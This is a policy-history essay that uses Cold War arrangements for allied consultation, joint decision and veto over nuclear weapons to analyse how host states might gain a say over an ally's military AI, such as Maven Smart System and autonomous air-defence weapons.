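# Nuclear consultation between allies as a model for governing military AI

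## Weapons and AI systems that belong to an ally

Nuclear consultation between allies is the set of agreements, procedures and habits through which a state tries to gain some say over an ally's nuclear weapons. It dates from 1943, when Britain and the United States were building the atomic bomb, and it spread during the Cold War as the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe and Asia. Governments that hosted these weapons or depended on them for their safety bargained for information, a promise of consultation before firing, the power to refuse, and occasionally a physical key. Many of the same governments now also depend on an ally's artificial intelligence (AI). American forces use AI to find targets, and some of their weapons can engage targets automatically. They operate these systems from allied territory and alongside allied troops. Many writers have proposed nuclear history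 as a guide to governing AI, but few have looked at how allies tried to restrain each other.

### What a host gains and what it risks

A host state lets an ally keep or operate forces on its territory. The deploying state, most often the United States, owns and commands those forces. Germany and South Korea are two major hosts. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg 2020) reports that together they hosted dozens of American installations and more than 60,000 American troops at the time.

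A foreign base gives its host protection. An enemy that attacks a country hosting American forces will probably kill Americans in the first hours, and so has to expect a war with the United States. But the base is also a target, which exposes the host to a risk it does not fully control. If the deploying state uses the base to attack a third country, that country may hit back at the base, and people living nearby will suffer for a decision their own government did not make. If the weapons at the base are nuclear, the retaliation could destroy the host.

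Political scientists, following Glenn Snyder, distinguish two fears a state may have about an ally. Abandonment is the fear that the ally will stay out when it is needed, and entrapment is the fear that the ally will drag the state into an unwanted war. Trying to reduce one tends to aggravate the other. A host that demands a strong say over its ally's forces lowers the risk of entrapment, but the ally may then wonder whether the base is worth having, and the enemy may wonder whether the host would ever let anyone use it. A host that asks for no say keeps its ally happy but has no way to restrain it.

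NATO's founding treaty of 1949 addresses both fears, but loosely. Article 4 commits members to consult whenever any of them believes its territory, political independence or security is threatened. Under Article 5, members regard an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, though each decides for itself what action to take. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, decides by consensus, so one determined member can hold up a decision. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's senior operational commander, is always an American officer. None of this gives a host country control over what American forces do on purely American orders, so hosts have often sought separate promises.

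### Two kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The American military deployed two examples, the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, in the 1980s. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that both contained expert systems, an early form of AI, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that mode on. Operators decide when and where to use the automatic mode, but they do not have to decide whether to engage each target.

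An AI decision tool is software that gathers data and proposes targets or plans for people to approve. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who write for a research centre at Georgetown University, define these tools by six functions. The tools take in and organise data of all kinds, generate information suited to each user, let users build their own displays and reports, automate some steps in carrying out a decision, share a common picture with others, and connect directly to existing military systems. Their examples include Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

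A person's approval formally separates the two kinds, but the scrutiny behind that approval varies. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that several Western militaries require only "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, which leaves room for judgement and does not oblige anyone to control every action on the battlefield. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions at great speed, with no time to check them, is not so different from the Patriot operator who has switched on the automatic mode. An ally that is told "a human decides" therefore still does not know how carefully that person checks the machine's suggestions.

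### How Maven gets from a sensor to a proposed strike

The best-documented AI decision tool is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which American forces used in the Iran war of 2026. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to give troops AI tools. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs how the system works from public demonstrations, news reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

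Maven first combines drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written documents into a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 separate sources. Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, then search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. An analyst checks the label. The models do the first pass because there are too many images for people to search. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery.

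A box around a vehicle marks only a possible target. Maven also compares it with other information, open and secret, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases, according to Defense One (2026). Soldiers then identify and locate the possible targets, discard those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest by priority, and assign them to units that can fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews and observation to describe this sequence, which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon.

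For that last step, Maven's recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft, guns or other units that could hit the target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software then sends the proposed strike, a target paired with a suggested weapon, to the chain of command for approval. Once a commander approves it, the user can order the strike from the same screen, watch the result through the same sensors and file a damage assessment. Newer versions add large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so that an analyst can ask about the data in ordinary English and get possible courses of action.

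The gain is mostly in labour and time. Probasco found that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. This result came from an exercise rather than combat. Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and it is hard to see how they could consult an ally in that time.

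Another difficulty for a host is that a single operation can be spread across several countries. The satellite may be over one country, the servers in a second, the analyst in a third and the aircraft's base in a fourth, where people nearby can see only the aircraft.

### NATO's own version

On 25 March 2025 NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA) finalised the purchase of MSS NATO, a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). It was bought for Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO under SACEUR. The allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, and the procurement took six months, one of the quickest in NATO's history. A representative of SACEUR's headquarters told the defence publication Janes that nine NATO nations were already using Maven. The Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains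 to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) describes it as the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system. NATO has installed it at SACEUR's headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands, although a vice admiral quoted by Janes thought NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding its uses.

Owning a version is a form of access, and probably a valuable one, since allied officers learn what the software can do and where it goes wrong. It does not give them access to the American version. Maven restricts what each user can see according to role and security clearance. Probasco presents this as an advantage, and it did help NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. But it also means that officers from different countries can use the same software and see different information, and the deploying state decides how different it is.

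Europeans had also assumed that AI-enabled weapon systems bought from the United States would keep meeting the allies' shared principles for responsible use, according to a November brief by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026). ICDS argues that American policy has since moved away from those principles in favour of speed. If so, the allies have bought into a system whose main developer no longer works to the standard they expected.

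### Navies that steer each other's craft

Members of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, have gone beyond sharing software and controlled one another's uncrewed craft in a series of naval trials called Maritime Big Play. During an exercise in Portugal in September 2024, personnel from all three countries used a command centre there to steer uncrewed vessels in Australian waters, more than 10,000 miles away (Royal Navy, 2024). The next month, at Jervis Bay on Australia's east coast, the partners deployed about 30 systems and tested software called Strike Net. Britain used it to control American and Australian remotely piloted craft, and the United States and Australia used it to control British ones, according to the Royal Navy. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* adds that operators in the United States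 controlled craft near Jervis Bay while operators at Jervis Bay controlled craft off the American coast.

In July 2025, operators in Australia controlled a very large British underwater vehicle in the United Kingdom, then passed control back to Britain from Jervis Bay, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test underwater autonomous systems* (2025). A later trial on Australia's east coast included live weapons. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting-edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports that an Australian one-way-attack munition called OWL-B struck a target at range. The partners planned to work in 2026 towards a single three-nation fleet of uncrewed systems with a shared approach to command software, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead* (2026). Singsit's *AUKUS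 partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026) reports that they tested again off Southern California in October.

These trials are better evidence about remote control than about autonomy, because people steered many of the craft, and a one-way-attack munition may have a human operator until impact. Still, the trials separate ownership from control, which used to go together. When an American bomber is stationed at a British airfield, the United States both owns and crews it. In the AUKUS trials, one navy may own an uncrewed vessel while a second steers it in a third country's waters. The terms "host state" and "deploying state" would need adapting to fit that arrangement.

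Entrapment also becomes a risk for both sides. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026) that if an autonomous system belonging to an ally under American protection opens fire, the United States may inherit an escalation it never chose, too fast for the allies to consult each other as promised. Each country writes its own rules about when a machine may fire and when it needs human approval, and these rules do not automatically match. Oktenli is warning of a possibility and has no actual incident to cite, but the combined fleet that AUKUS is planning would create the conditions for it.

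### Who has compared AI with nuclear weapons

The fullest survey of the comparison is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address. One group looks at the first years of the atomic age, when scientists tried secrecy and governments briefly discussed handing the technology to an international body. Another borrows from strategy between rivals, such as adapting mutual assured destruction into a threat to sabotage any state that races for superintelligence. A large group concerns international institutions and treaties, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The rest draw lessons for domestic regulation from the safety and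 liability rules for nuclear power.

Consultation between allies is not one of the four problem areas. The closest match is a study of when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The search method may explain some of the gap, because the terms Hatz lists include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", and a paper about NATO's nuclear procedures could easily use none of them. Even so, a review this broad would probably have found a well-developed literature on the subject if one existed.

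Hatz accepts the usual objections to the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop. Software is hard to detect and changes quickly, and governments do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about nuclear dangers after Hiroshima. But Hatz disputes the critics' conclusion that these differences make the comparison useless. Nuclear history can supply concepts, show what will fail and make bold proposals thinkable, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. Working out why a nuclear rule would not carry over to AI is also instructive. Hatz acknowledges that the evidence is weak, since there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it.

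The objections to the nuclear model are somewhat weaker for an ally's military AI than for AI in general. Patriot batteries, for example, are a narrow class of military hardware that governments own. But the objections apply almost fully to Maven, because it is commercial software that changes constantly, and outsiders cannot detect its use.

Lin-Greenberg's 2020 article, an early work that starts from alliance politics, argued that AI would strain alliance decision-making for three reasons. AI speeds up military operations, which leaves allies less time to debate. Allies also trust AI to different degrees. In a 2018 survey, 13 percent of respondents in Japan trusted it, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. Finally, an adversary can use AI to fake statements by allied leaders, feeding allies' constant fears of abandonment and entrapment. Lin-Greenberg also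 cited surveys in which 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. Either government might therefore object to an ally using these weapons on its soil. The article did not propose nuclear consultation as a model.

Lin-Greenberg looked to the Cold War for a remedy. Until 1978, NATO's analysts expected the Soviet Union and its allies to need 30 days to prepare an attack, which left Western leaders a week to decide on a response. When Warsaw Pact forces improved, the estimate fell to 14 days, leaving leaders four days to decide. NATO responded by improving its communications and giving its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures by themselves. Lin-Greenberg suggested the same for AI through predelegation, which gives commanders authority in advance to act without asking again. This would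 save time because the allies would have their say before a crisis, when no one yet knows what it will be. Lin-Greenberg conceded that junior commanders might then use force in ways their governments did not want.

The article relied on older cases, because in 2020 there was little allied use of AI to study. Its point about time still holds, but its point about trust looks weaker, at least for headquarters. In 2019 the general in charge of the US Air Force's combat command was not yet willing to rely on AI analysis of drone video. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that by early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for Maven, and NATO had taken six months to buy its own version. The surveys measured the opinions of the public, which does not decide what to buy. Public opinion may matter more when weapons are visible and based on a country's own soil, as nuclear missiles were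 in the 1980s.

Three questions apply to any arrangement between a host state and a deploying state, nuclear or not: what the host consents to, whether it can check compliance, and what it can do if the deploying state ignores the agreement. The host may consent to an object arriving on its territory, such as a warhead or a missile battery, or to an act, such as a bomber taking off on a particular mission, and this choice determines which later events require its agreement. Anyone with a view of the runway can count bombers, but to learn whether software proposed a bomber's target, the host needs records that the deploying state keeps. If the deploying state ignores the agreement, the host may be able to protest, close the base, or withhold a key the weapon needs to fire, but in some cases it will find out only after the strike.

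## Being told, being consulted, deciding jointly and holding a veto

A host and a deploying state may agree on which events concern the host and still disagree about what the deploying state owes it when one happens. Cold War governments offered four kinds of commitment. The deploying state could promise to tell the host what it was doing or had done. It could promise to consult the host, which meant asking for its view before deciding, with no duty to follow it. It could promise that both governments would decide jointly. Or it could recognise the host's veto, the power to stop the act by refusing agreement.

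These promises differ most clearly when the two governments disagree. If the deploying state has promised only information, it need not consider the host's opinion. If it has promised consultation, it can listen to the host's objection and still go ahead. If it has recognised a veto, it has to stop. A promise of joint decision, which Britain and the United States have had since 1951, is less clear because it leaves open whether the state that owns the weapons may act alone if the two cannot agree.

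*No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO would have decided to use nuclear weapons, notes that in many Cold War crises "consultation" in practice meant informing the allies of a decision already taken. The United States also kept nuclear weapons in countries whose governments it believed it did not need to consult at all, according to a Kennedy-era document described in the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020).

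### Consent, given and withdrawn

The earliest promise was also the strongest. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain and the United States agreed not to use the atomic bomb against third parties "without each other's consent". This gave each country a veto over such use by the other, wherever the bomb was located.

The British veto had its only test before Hiroshima, when American officials told the British of their decision to use the bomb on Japan. The British raised no objection, so the episode doesn't show whether the veto would have held. *No Annihilation Without Representation* considers it debatable whether an objection would have changed the decision.

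The clause lasted less than five years. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted it removed, and in January 1948 the two governments in effect cancelled it by adopting a looser arrangement, the modus vivendi. The American official Robert Lovett later remarked that a main reason for the modus vivendi had been to kill an agreement that gave Britain "the veto on the use of atomic weapons" (quoted in a note in Jones 2011, *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*).

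Britain thus gave up its right of consent just before it began hosting American bombers. The B-29s arrived in eastern England that summer, during the Berlin crisis, officially for "visits of goodwill and training purposes". Letters exchanged in April 1950 assured Britain that it could end the arrangement, but did not cover how the Americans might use the bombers in the meantime. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had already asked what would happen if the United States began operations from British airfields before Britain was at war.

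### What Attlee won and Acheson took back

On 30 November 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, President Truman told reporters that the United States would use every weapon it had, and that use of the atomic bomb had always been under active consideration. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days. Duke's 1985 Oxford thesis, *United States Defence Bases in the United Kingdom*, reconstructs what happened there.

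Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked for this in writing, and Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better. The next day they talked alone in the president's study, and Attlee came out wanting to announce that neither country would use the bomb without first consulting the other. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, was horrified, because he thought the president could not commit to any limit on his power to order the bomb's use. The published communiqué contained only Truman's "hope" that world conditions would never call for the bomb, and his "desire" to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation.

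Truman had privately promised Attlee consultation, but the communiqué he published was weaker than a promise to keep the British informed. The British kept a record that mentioned consultation, and the Americans refused to accept it. Attlee nevertheless told his Cabinet that Truman would not authorise the bomb without prior consultation, except in extreme urgency, such as an atomic attack on the United States. Shortly before his death, Acheson said of Attlee's success in the study: "we had to unachieve that." He added that the Americans had been willing to talk about consultation and had objected only to needing British agreement. That account is hard to reconcile with the communiqué, which does not contain the word "consultation".

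### From the bomb to the bases

British officials kept asking, but over the next year they moved from seeking a general right to be consulted about the bomb to seeking a say in the use of British airfields. Acheson had always answered the general request with his argument about the president's powers, but the airfields gave Britain a different claim because they were its own. Sir Oliver Franks, the ambassador in Washington, explained that Bevin did not want the American ambassador ringing him one night to say, "Our planes are taking off in five minutes, do you mind?"

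In talks in September 1951, the Americans accepted that their use of British bases affected British sovereignty, and that it was natural to seek British acquiescence before launching a war from them. Franks drafted a formula the following month. Harold Macmillan, as prime minister, later told the Commons that this understanding "depended upon no formal document" (Hansard, 1957). Winston Churchill, who had succeeded Attlee, persuaded Truman to publish it in January 1952. Their communiqué reaffirmed that American use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments, depending on the circumstances at the time.

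Unlike the Quebec Agreement, the communiqué gives Britain no say over an American bomb dropped from anywhere other than the British bases, but it applies to those bases whatever the aircraft are carrying. When an MP asked Macmillan which non-nuclear uses of the bases needed a joint decision, he replied that the understanding did not limit joint decision to nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1960). *US Forces in the UK* (Brooke-Holland, 2015), a House of Commons Library note, reports that later governments have confirmed that the understanding includes combat operations by American aircraft. It also points out that the communiqué does not define an "emergency". Because of Macmillan's answer, the formula still matters for a conventional bombing campaign, such as the one American bombers flew from a British base in 2026.

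In March 1953 Anthony Eden, Churchill's foreign secretary, tried to recover the wider promise from the new Eisenhower administration. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was willing to repeat the words about bases. But when asked about the bomb itself, President Eisenhower said it would be "treasonous" to make a binding promise to consult Britain in all circumstances.

### Who decides, and about which forces

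For several years nobody had written down how a joint decision would happen. Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, traces the procedure to Britain's need for its own plans for nuclear retaliation and to pressure from Parliament. Robert Murphy signed it for the United States and Sir Patrick Dean for Britain in June 1958. Their *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) specifies that the president and the prime minister would make the decision themselves and "would speak personally with each other". The procedure covered American strategic bombers in Britain, British bombers that would carry nuclear weapons, and the intermediate-range ballistic missiles that Britain was about to receive.

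The procedure did not apply to American forces outside the United Kingdom, and the United States kept the right to withdraw its air units from Britain and redeploy them. A prime minister could therefore stop the bombers attacking from Britain, but could not stop them leaving and attacking from somewhere else. On warning that an attack was under way, the American bomber commander could also launch his alert aircraft towards their targets without the prime minister's agreement, because taking off did not count as committing them to the attack. The aircraft could not pass a set line without further orders.

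An American paper of January 1961 restated the personal decision and noted that Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, should be added to the list. The understanding mentioned NATO forces under SACEUR, but the submarines came under NATO's Atlantic commander. To cover them, President Johnson and Prime Minister Harold Wilson extended the wording in 1965 to forces "assigned or earmarked for assignment to a NATO commander". This applied only to forces in the United Kingdom and in British territorial waters, including Bermuda. Using a submarine's missiles therefore required a joint decision at its British anchorage but not in the open ocean.

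### Veto or courtesy

The argument over what "joint decision" meant became public in the early 1980s, when the United States was preparing to base cruise missiles in Britain. Margaret Thatcher's government faced demands for a dual key but updated the Murphy–Dean procedure instead, according to the National Security Archive. British Cabinet committee minutes published by the Archive show that the Americans agreed to a radical redrafting after British officials assured them that it was separate from the dual key and from what the government would say in public. On 12 May 1983, five days before the two sides signed the new text, Thatcher told the Commons that nobody could fire a nuclear weapon from British territory "without the agreement of the British Prime Minister" (Hansard, 1983). Officials said the government had never before published the arrangement so explicitly, according to a press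 report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

Margaret Thatcher interpreted joint decision as a veto. In a television interview, transcribed on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's website, she said Ronald Reagan had also indicated that it implied one. Lord Jenkins of Putney, a critic, disputed her account in the House of Lords. According to Hansard (1984), he said Reagan's actual words had been "a sort of veto, doesn't it?" and that Reagan's own officials had then told him it was not one.

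Lord Trefgarne, the minister answering Jenkins, at first preferred to rely on Reagan's words. When Jenkins asked him to quote them, he replied that the government relied only on confidential exchanges, not on any public statement. He added that Washington had confirmed that the president's understanding was "entirely consistent" with Thatcher's. Jenkins retorted that, since neither leader would publicly confirm that they meant the same thing, people must conclude that they did not (Hansard, *Cruise Missiles Firing Control*). His inference is weak, because a president had other reasons to keep quiet. If he had publicly conceded a veto to Britain, other countries receiving the missiles could have asked for one too, and the Soviet Union might have doubted that the missiles would ever be launched.

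Several Americans, however, denied that there was a veto. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told Duke that the 1952 wording left "considerable latitude for interpretation" but that nobody had intended a veto. Acheson told a congressional committee in secret that the communiqué was not an agreement in the international political sense. Duke concludes that most American officials took "joint decision" as a promise to inform Britain, which is a weaker commitment than consultation, let alone a veto. Duke's main example is the Middle East war of 1973, when the United States put its forces around the world on high alert, including those in Britain, without consulting the British government. This is weaker evidence than Duke thinks, because the 1958 procedure covered committing forces to an attack, and an alert falls well short of that.

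The American papers from the time of the 1952 agreement support the British reading of it. A briefing paper for the talks with Churchill advised American negotiators to "frankly agree" that the United States could not use the bases in hostilities without British consent. A few weeks later James Richards, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained about this concession, saying the communiqué had told Russia that American planes would not bomb it from British airfields without prior British consent.

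The veto reading therefore seems to be the better account of what the two governments agreed for an attack launched from British soil with time for a telephone call, though Britain had no way to enforce it. Ministers also evaded the question of whether each launch needed new consent, and never resolved it. Lord Kennet asked whether launching a cruise missile would need the prime minister's "specific and immediate agreement", or whether Britain's existing agreement to the "use" of the bases already covered it. According to Hansard, Lord Glenarthur answered by pointing to the 1952 communiqué. If the government was sure of its veto, it could have answered yes to the first part of the question.

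Consultation may influence a decision even when it is only a courtesy. Eisenhower remarked that if the British were to fight alongside the Americans, "we cannot expect wholly to disregard their views", though he made an exception for a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. Jones argues in a 2011 article that British opinion acted as a restraint because Washington would need allied support in a general war, even though the Americans were determined to decide alone.

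### What other hosts obtained

Canada, Norway and West Germany all got less than Britain did, but Italy did at least as well. It had a dual key on the American Jupiter missiles planned for its territory, so neither Italy nor the United States could fire them alone. *No Annihilation Without Representation* records that Italy then persuaded a reluctant Washington to extend the arrangement to all nuclear weapons based in Italy.

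In 1951 the Americans wanted advance permission to use Canadian bases and airspace for nuclear bombers. Canada would give it if the Soviet Union attacked North America or a NATO member, and in those cases did not insist even on being told. But it would not give advance permission to respond to an attack on American forces elsewhere, because it feared that a war in Asia would spread. The Americans proposed that the two governments instead compare their views of dangerous situations around the world, so that each would know what the other thought before a crisis. They wanted the talks to be "informal and exploratory" and to commit neither government.

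Three years later Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, was still uneasy. Dulles had announced that the United States would retaliate at places "of our own choosing", and Pearson wondered whom "our" included. He called for "an agreed collective decision" and offered the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". He treated the two as the same promise, although allies can be consulted without sharing in the decision.

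In 1960 Norway asked for a guarantee that the allies would not use atomic weapons against targets on its territory or in its waters without its government's approval. This would have been a veto over where the bombs landed, whereas the British arrangement concerned where the aircraft took off. General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, replied that a NATO commander would obtain "prior approval" from the national authorities "to the maximum practicable extent". Because the commander would judge what was practicable, this did not give Norway a veto.

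West Germany stood to suffer from nuclear weapons fired from its soil and aimed at it. In 1967 it asked Washington for immediate notice whenever SACEUR requested nuclear weapons for use from or on German soil, and for joint consultations before any release, the political decision to make the weapons available to commanders. It also wanted to confirm any selective nuclear use by German units under SACEUR's orders. The two governments reached a consultation agreement in 1968, and the Germans later sought further reassurance from President Nixon. They did not press for a veto over the Americans, because a slow decision might have meant more destruction inside Germany and because German officials thought that "several fingers on the 'safety catch'" would make deterrence less credible.

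West Germany's agreement with Britain, in force from 1971, has the most exact definition of consultation in any of these cases. A British government paper of 1983 records that the prime minister was required to "consult directly with" the German chancellor, "but not to secure the agreement of" the chancellor, before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany. This duty applied even if there was no chance to consult within NATO. Britain therefore offered Germany less when deploying its own weapons than it claimed from the United States when hosting American ones.

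France took longest to promise consultation. From 1974 it deployed the Pluton, a short-range nuclear missile that it would probably have fired at Soviet forces on West German territory. West Germany asked for such a promise for more than a decade. President François Mitterrand gave one in February 1986, covering the use of French tactical nuclear weapons against targets in West Germany, but the two countries had not worked out how to put it into practice when the Cold War ended.

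American officials were equally careful about the word "consultation" inside NATO. In a 1968 questionnaire, NATO's staff asked members whether consultation should aim at a "convergency of judgment" about when, where and how to use the weapons. Washington deliberately did not answer. At a NATO meeting in May 1974, Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, gave the American position that consultation "does not have as an objective the development of a collective view". He was telling the allies that they would be free to speak, but that the purpose of consulting them was not to get their agreement. *No Annihilation Without Representation* quotes the statement but mistakenly calls Rumsfeld the defence secretary.

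Not every government wanted a greater say. In the mid-1950s some in the Danish government worried that sharing in nuclear decisions would mean sharing responsibility for them, and that voters would press the government to say no if they knew it could influence a decision.

### The same promises for autonomous weapons

Nuclear promises between allies worked best when they named an act and the people who would decide on it. "Joint decision" was vague in 1952 but much clearer in 1958, when it meant that the US president and the British prime minister would talk before committing certain forces to an attack. For an autonomous weapon, the closest equivalent is activation, because after that no human decision remains for a second government to share.

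All four promises can apply to activation. The deploying state could tell the host when its forces have activated such a weapon, or ask the host's view before they do so. Activation could require authorisation from both governments, or the host could have the power to forbid it. But the promise has to cover both activation and the limits set with it: the area the weapon may search, how long it may search, and what kinds of target it may attack. A host that agrees to the launch of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to strike, without agreeing on these limits has in effect consented to every target the munition might pick.

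Judging by the nuclear record, a deploying state could honour such a promise and still leave the host with little control by defining the act narrowly. When the British discussed a joint decision on moving cruise missiles out of their bases in 1983, the Americans objected that moving the missiles protected the missiles and was separate from using them. An American commander could similarly argue that switching a Patriot battery to its automatic mode protects the battery and is not an attack. Often this would be true, and many hosts would not want to delay their own air defence. But because the promise can be narrowed in this way, a host should ask for a separate one about weapons launched from its territory against a third country, where the case for delay is much stronger.

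An ally can also avoid its promise to a host government by moving the weapon. An uncrewed vessel that leaves the host's port and activates its weapons on the high seas would fall outside any promise that covers only territorial waters, as Polaris submarines did after 1965. The host government could still forbid the vessel to leave port for such a mission, if it knew about the mission.

### The same promises for AI decision tools

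A tool like Maven has no moment of activation that matters in the way the decision to use a nuclear weapon does. It runs all the time, in peace and war, possibly on servers in another country. A person does decide on each strike, and if the aircraft flies from a British base, the 1952 formula applies whether the software or an analyst found the target. Even a veto over the strike would therefore not let Britain veto the use of the software.

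A veto over the software itself is difficult to define. A host could forbid its ally to use Maven for missions from its territory, but the same database may feed the intelligence, the flight plan and the choice of weapon, so it would be hard to say when a mission no longer relied on Maven. The host could more sensibly apply a clear condition to strikes instead, and refuse any for which its ally could not show that a person had checked the target independently.

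Software could limit a joint decision before the leaders discuss it. Even if a president and a prime minister speak personally before a strike, the software may already have chosen which targets to show them and ranked the ways of hitting them. They would then be deciding together about a list that one side's system drew up. The promise of a joint decision would technically be kept, but the prime minister would have fewer options than its wording suggests. Consulting on each target would be too slow in any case. Something like the Canadian talks of 1951 might still work, with governments comparing their views in advance on questions such as which kinds of target software may propose. Denmark's worry would then apply again, because a host that helped choose those kinds of target would share the blame for them.

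Being told is the weakest of the four promises, but it still has a definite meaning for AI decision tools. The deploying state can say whether its forces use such a tool to plan strikes from the host's bases, what the tool is allowed to propose, how long people spend checking its proposals, and when any of this changes. The host can tell whether it has been given this information, though not always whether the information is true. A veto over activating autonomous weapons is clear enough to be worth demanding, but for a decision tool, a host would probably get more from a detailed list of what its ally must report than from a promise of "joint decision".

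## Consent to what is brought onto the territory

The British formula of 1952 let American bombers in and reserved a say over what they did from British airfields. Other hosts tried to control the arrival of the weapons instead. This lets the host decide in peacetime, at its own pace, without anyone having to reach the prime minister while aircraft wait to take off. A host that keeps nuclear weapons out also gives an enemy one less reason to attack it. But the two governments have to agree on what counts as bringing a weapon in, and the host has to be able to tell when it happens. Japan, Denmark and New Zealand all had trouble with one or the other.

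### Japan's right to prior consultation

In June 1955 Japan's foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, told the Diet, the country's parliament, that the American ambassador had confirmed the United States would not bring in atomic bombs without Japan's approval. Kristensen's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella*, which draws on declassified American documents, reports that the embassy then told Shigemitsu in a secret letter that the ambassador had made no such commitment. Shigemitsu assured the ambassador that nothing in the Diet debate bound the United States, but he did not correct his statement to the Diet. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi was still repeating the claim in 1957.

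That same summer Japan secretly agreed to let in American missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, as long as the warheads stayed out. Japan would let the warheads in too if both governments later thought them necessary. The rule was clear because a warhead is a separate object that someone has to ship.

Kishi obtained the formal commitment he wanted when the two countries revised their security treaty. He and Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, set it out in their *Exchanged Notes, Regarding the Implementation of Article VI* (1960). The notes made three matters "the subjects of prior consultation": major changes in the deployment of American forces into Japan, major changes in their equipment, and the use of Japanese bases for combat operations other than the defence of Japan. An American briefing paper in the National Security Archive also records President Eisenhower's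 public assurance that the United States did not intend to act against the Japanese government's wishes, so that, at least in public, Japan had something close to a veto.

The notes do not mention nuclear weapons or define "major changes". The two governments put their definitions in an unpublished Record of Discussion, which Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama and Ambassador Douglas MacArthur II signed on 6 January 1960. It defined a major change in equipment as "the introduction into Japan of nuclear weapons", including intermediate and long-range missiles, and the building of bases for them. It did not define "introduction". Short-range missiles without nuclear components did not count. Another clause said that prior consultation would not affect "present procedures" for deploying American forces, including the entry of American warships into Japanese ports. These ships were already calling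 there without anyone asking what was on board.

### The dispute over port calls

American officials took "introduction" to mean placing or installing a weapon on Japanese soil, so it did not cover a ship calling at a port with nuclear weapons aboard. Wampler (2009), who edited a collection of declassified American papers on the dispute, describes how Tokyo learned of this limit on its right three years after Japan had signed, and from the ally that right was meant to restrain. In April 1963 Ambassador Edwin Reischauer visited Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira to ask for more careful language in public. Ohira had no Japanese copy of the Record, so Reischauer took him through the English one. Ohira then observed that "introduction" in this sense did not apply to the "hypothetical" case of nuclear weapons on ships passing through Japanese waters.

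Despite the understanding, the United States objected to what Japanese officials said in public. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documents show U.S. pressed Japan in 1964 not to reverse* quotes an American memorandum of September 1964 describing new statements from Tokyo as "clearly inconsistent with a confidential understanding" on port calls, transits and overflights. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato went further and announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or permit their introduction.

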